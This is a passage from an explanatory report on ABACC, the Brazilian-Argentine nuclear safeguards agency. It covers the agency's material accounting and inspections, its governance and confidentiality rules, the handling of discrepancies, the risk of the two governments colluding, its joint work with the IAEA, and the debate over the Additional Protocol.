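This accounting begins with a declaration, so if a government supplied a secret plant with uranium that had never entered the accounts, the declared areas would still balance. Brazil has large uranium reserves, and ore is outside the SCCC until someone purifies it. Article IV covers all nuclear material, so a secret purification plant would break the treaty as soon as it produced suitable material, but no declared stock would be short. Both countries had built enrichment plants in secret before 1991, so the drafters knew this problem from experience.

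The accounts are much more likely to reveal a secret plant that takes its uranium from a declared one. To obtain 25 kg of uranium-235 from fuel at 4 per cent, a government would need at least 625 kg of uranium, even if it wasted none. That is more than forty times the measurement error in the hypothetical factory. The government would probably have to falsify the records, get past the seals and deceive inspectors who took their own measurements.

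ABACC also looks for undeclared work at declared sites. In 2024 its inspectors made 61 visits to check plants against their declared designs and 17 unannounced inspections, 15 of them in Brazil. They also collected 56 environmental samples for uranium particle analysis. Particles enriched beyond the declared level would suggest that a plant had made material its operator had not reported. Marzo and colleagues see an advantage in using inspectors from the other country's nuclear sector, because their expertise lets them recheck a plant's technical features at each visit.

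None of these methods would find a plant that ABACC did not know about. The Annex introduces its list of measures with "such as", so the Commission can probably approve others, but the Annex sets out no procedure for searching an undeclared site. Bins quotes the IAEA's 1993 admission that no international safeguards system can physically prevent a clandestine programme. Detecting one is a separate problem that generally requires information from outside the accounts.

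For 2024, ABACC's Secretariat found no evidence that either country had broken its commitments under the Guadalajara Agreement. That finding is well supported for the 75 declared facilities and much less so for the rest of the two countries' territory.

The IAEA separates these two questions in its conclusions. In 2024, 137 countries had both full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access to look for undeclared work. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) reports that the agency could conclude for 75 of them that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material.

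## How the agency is governed and who inspects whom

The credibility of ABACC's findings depends partly on who makes them. Brazil and Argentina fund the agency, appoint the people who govern it and propose its inspectors. Articles VI to XIX of the Guadalajara Agreement are designed to keep either government from judging its own compliance.

In the text FUNAG published, ABACC has legal personality and one task, running the SCCC. It can hire services, go to court and represent both countries before outsiders on SCCC business. It needs the two countries' express permission to sign an international agreement. They gave it quickly, and ABACC signed the Quadripartite Agreement with the IAEA the day after the Guadalajara Agreement took effect.

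### The Commission and the Secretariat

The Commission, ABACC's governing body, has four members, two from each country. It approves the working procedures that the Secretariat negotiates with the governments, appoints the professional staff, approves the budget and draws up the list of inspectors. It also supervises the Secretariat and reports to both governments once a year.

In December 2025 ABACC listed one foreign ministry diplomat and one nuclear official for each country. The nuclear officials came from Argentina's Nuclear Regulatory Authority (ARN) and Brazil's National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN). A newer Brazilian regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Authority (ANSN), attended a meeting with the IAEA for Brazil in November 2026, so it may take over CNEN's seat.

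The treaty has no voting rule, although the Commission has two members from each country and can easily tie. Under Article XI the Commission writes its own rules, which may cover voting, but it does not seem to have published them. If decisions need a majority, each country can block any change to the procedures. The drafters probably wanted that, since neither government would have let the other outvote it on access to its enrichment plants.

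The Secretariat does the daily work, with six Argentine and six Brazilian professionals and eleven administrative and auxiliary staff. An Argentine and a Brazilian jointly head each of its four technical sections. The most senior official of each nationality serves as Secretary in alternate years, with the other as deputy. Article XII gave the first turn to the country that was not the host. The seat is in Rio de Janeiro, so Argentina went first, and Jorge Coll signed the Quadripartite Agreement as ABACC's representative.

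ABACC's archives in Rio hold Argentina's nuclear accounts as well as Brazil's, so Argentina needed some assurance that Brazilian officials would not read them. *Decreto No 1.090, de 21 de março de 1994* (1994), published in the Diário Oficial, contains the headquarters agreement that ABACC and the Brazilian government signed in March 1992. The agreement bars searches of ABACC's premises, archives and mail, and lets the agency use codes and sealed bags as an embassy does. One article weakens these protections by preserving Brazil's freedom to take undefined "appropriate" measures to protect its interests. The agreement came into force only on 7 March 1994, about two years after ABACC began work in Rio.

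Article XIV forbids ABACC to release confidential information about either country's nuclear programme without that country's consent. Commissioners, staff and inspectors must keep this information secret even after they leave. Each country punishes its own nationals for leaks, wherever they occur, so if an Argentine inspector sold the design of a Brazilian centrifuge, Brazil would have to rely on Argentina to prosecute. The secrecy rule is probably why ABACC's annual reports give totals rather than results for each plant.

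Article XVI requires the two countries to provide funds "equitably" but sets no shares or minimum. ABACC (2017) put the 2015 budget at about US$5 million.

### How an engineer becomes an inspector

Argentina's government might, for example, propose an Argentine engineer who works for a nuclear company in Buenos Aires as an inspector. If the Commission considers her qualified, it adds her to the list. The Secretariat then picks her for a particular inspection, and under Article XIII it can send her only to a plant in Brazil.

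While on duty, an ABACC inspector answers only to the Secretariat, which gives her instructions and receives her report. Neither her employer nor her government has authority over what she examines or writes. When the mission ends, she returns to her regular job.

None of ABACC's inspectors work for it full-time, so they get little practice at inspecting despite their industry expertise. In 2024, according to ABACC, the Secretariat called on 28 of its 47 Argentine inspectors and 27 of its 53 Brazilian ones. The Argentines spent 387 inspector-days in Brazil, or about 14 days each. The Brazilians spent 156 in Argentina, or about six days each, even though Argentina has twice as many facilities. Brazil's transfer of used fuel at Angra 2 explains part of the gap.

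ABACC tries to make up for this with training. It ran four courses and two workshops for inspectors in 2024, and ten new Argentine inspectors took its general course in October 2026.

The first inspections took place in 1992. ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries* puts the total at 1,000 by 2000, 2,000 by 2009 and 3,000 by 2018, a fairly steady rate of a little over 100 a year. ABACC completed its full inspection plan in 2020 despite the pandemic. It carried out 112 inspections in 2024, 60 in Brazil and 52 in Argentina. ABACC's latest figures, for 2025, are 119 inspections and 98 inspectors.

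### What happens when something is missing

Suppose the Argentine engineer finds 199 cylinders of uranium in a Brazilian store whose records list 200. She reports this to the Secretariat, whose planning and evaluation section studies her report and proposes what to do. If the evaluation confirms a discrepancy in the records, the Secretariat must tell the Commission immediately, however small the discrepancy is.

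The Commission then notifies Brazil, which has to correct the problem. The treaty does not require anyone to tell the Argentine government yet, although the two Argentine commissioners would already know. Most discrepancies would presumably be resolved at this stage, perhaps because the operator found the cylinder in the next building or a clerk had counted it twice. This lets an operator fix an honest mistake without a diplomatic quarrel, but a dishonest operator could use the procedure to gain time, because the treaty sets no deadline for the correction.

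If Brazil could not explain the missing cylinder, the Commission would have to consider whether Brazil had broken the treaty. If it found a breach, it would inform both governments. The lack of a voting rule matters most at this point, because Brazil's two commissioners could reject the finding and split the Commission two to two.

If the Commission deadlocked over a serious breach by Brazil, Argentina would have no official finding to show the rest of the world, but it could still respond. Under Article XIX, a serious breach by one country entitles the other to end the treaty or suspend all or part of it, and the article does not mention the Commission. The country that acts must notify the secretaries-general of the United Nations and the Organization of American States, but it does not have to give the six months' notice that ordinary withdrawal requires.

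The treaty does not define a serious breach, and it provides no court or arbitrator to decide whether one has happened. Article XVIII leaves disputes about the treaty's meaning to diplomacy. If Argentina ended the agreement in response to a Brazilian breach, its inspectors would lose their right under the agreement to enter Brazilian plants just when Argentina most wanted them there. Argentina would do better to suspend one of its own duties, such as admitting Brazilian inspectors, and keep the rest of the treaty in force.

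### Can ABACC be independent of the governments it checks?

On paper, ABACC depends heavily on Brazil and Argentina. Their officials sit on its Commission, their governments fund it, and its inspectors return to jobs in their nuclear industries. An inspector who embarrassed the neighbouring country might worry about promotion. Either government could also quietly weaken the agency by paying late or proposing too few good inspectors.

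The agency's defenders reply that each country's inspectors check only the other's plants. Tropepi and Danese (2025), the two countries' ambassadors to the UN, write in the memorandum *Observer status for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials* that this arrangement helps ensure impartial results. Marzo (2025), one of ABACC's two senior officials, calls the system "robust and independent".

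These sources have a stake in the matter, but the argument about nationality is a good one. An Argentine inspector has a national reason to look hard at a Brazilian plant, and a Brazilian inspector has the same reason in Argentina. This does not really show that the inspectors are impartial, but their biases work against concealment, and either government would need the other's help to silence the agency.

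CEBRI, a Brazilian foreign-policy think tank, offers another explanation for ABACC's survival, crediting "institutional insulation from foreign ministries" and continuity among technical experts. That may describe the Secretariat, but it is hard to reconcile with diplomats holding half the seats on the Commission, which appoints the Secretariat's professionals and gives them instructions. ABACC's steady inspection record is better evidence that neither government has tried to deprive it of resources, or at least that neither has succeeded.

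All of this assumes that the two countries want to catch each other. If relations became close enough, both might prefer not to look.

### What if both countries cheat together?

Mutual inspection can reassure Brazil and Argentina about each other, but it cannot by itself reassure Chile or the United States, because the two governments could agree to ignore each other's violations. This was a reasonable worry in 1991, since both countries had built enrichment plants in secret and resisted the NPT.

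The Quadripartite Agreement largely addresses this by adding inspectors whom neither country employs. It came into force on 4 March 1994, after ABACC had been inspecting for roughly two years without this outside check. Its text, in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), requires the IAEA to verify the SCCC's findings, partly through its own measurements and observations. The IAEA must also consider how effective the SCCC is, and the two agencies must avoid needless duplication.

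A protocol to the agreement divides the work between ABACC and the IAEA. ABACC collects reports from both countries, keeps the central accounts and sends the IAEA a monthly record of changes in the stocks. It also sends the IAEA a report of every inspection it makes under the agreement. Both agencies examine the design of each plant. They plan inspections together, and when both need samples, they take them at the same time from the same randomly chosen items. They also share cameras and measuring instruments.

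The IAEA plans its inspection effort at each plant on the assumption that ABACC will do its share. If the IAEA thinks ABACC has fallen short, a Liaison Committee of the two agencies and the two governments, or its subcommittee, must meet as soon as possible. The committee can propose a change to the planned effort. It meets at least once a year and held its 24th meeting in Rio on 3 November 2026.

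Argentina and Brazil, acting through ABACC, can object to individual IAEA inspectors, but if repeated refusals hamper inspections, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors. The two countries can also ask IAEA staff to read especially sensitive design documents on the premises instead of taking copies away.

ABACC and the IAEA draw separate conclusions from this shared evidence. ABACC's Secretariat judges whether Brazil and Argentina have complied with the Guadalajara Agreement, while the IAEA makes its judgment under the Quadripartite Agreement. ABACC can report a breach only to the two governments. Under the IAEA's statute, its Board reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which the two governments could not prevent by agreeing privately between themselves.

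If the two countries secretly tampered with a camera that ABACC and the IAEA share, both agencies would see the same false pictures. The IAEA also receives much of its accounting data through ABACC. The IAEA's own measurements therefore matter most to outsiders, and cutting them too far to save effort would bring back the risk of collusion between the two countries.

### The Euratom comparison

European countries put a regional agency between themselves and the IAEA before Brazil and Argentina did. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) had its own inspectors before the NPT existed. During the NPT negotiations, the Soviet Union objected that relying on them would let Western Europe inspect itself. The compromise was a joint agreement between seven European countries, Euratom and the IAEA, set out in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic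 of...* (1973).

The Brazilian press note that FUNAG prints with the Guadalajara Agreement says officials had studied the Euratom model. It also quotes Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, calling the planned South American agreement "sui generis", or one of a kind. The Quadripartite protocol entitles ABACC to treatment no less favourable than the IAEA gives regional systems of comparable independence and technical effectiveness, and Euratom is the obvious comparison.

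Euratom's structure is much stronger, though. The European Commission employs Euratom's inspectors full-time and can penalise an operator directly, whereas ABACC borrows its inspectors and can only notify a government. Euratom also has more members, so collusion would need more participants. ABACC's advantage is that its inspectors always come from the country with the most reason to be suspicious. Having only two members makes this possible, but it also leaves ABACC more exposed to collusion.

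### The dispute over the Additional Protocol

Ordinary IAEA inspections, like ABACC's, are weak at detecting secret plants. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection beyond the usual sites, but it has very rarely done so. In 1997 its Board approved the model for the Additional Protocol, which widens the IAEA's access and gives it more information, including about a country's uranium mines.

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* calls full-scope safeguards combined with an Additional Protocol the current "gold standard". It counts 47 countries, including Brazil and Argentina, that had full-scope safeguards but no Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024.

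Supporters of the protocol have a strong technical case, because two governments that wanted to cheat together would probably do it at an undeclared site.

Brazil's main objection is political. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazilian officials also want to protect their centrifuge technology, and they argue that inspectors from neighbouring Argentina already provide an assurance that other countries lack.

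Tropepi and Danese do not discuss the Additional Protocol, but two of their points bear on it. They correctly note that the Quadripartite Agreement fulfils both countries' safeguards obligations under the NPT, since the protocol is voluntary. They also write that Brazil and Argentina are among the countries that receive the most inspections, but this is a weaker defence because those inspections cover declared plants.

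In June 2011 Argentina and Brazil won a concession from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports. The group tightened its conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology and made an Additional Protocol one of them, but it agreed to accept a regional accounting arrangement backed by the IAEA in the meantime. That wording fits ABACC. Brazil has described this as recognition that the Quadripartite Agreement offers guarantees equivalent to an Additional Protocol's. For export purposes that is close to true, but the IAEA still cannot draw its broader conclusion about undeclared material in either country without an Additional Protocol in force.
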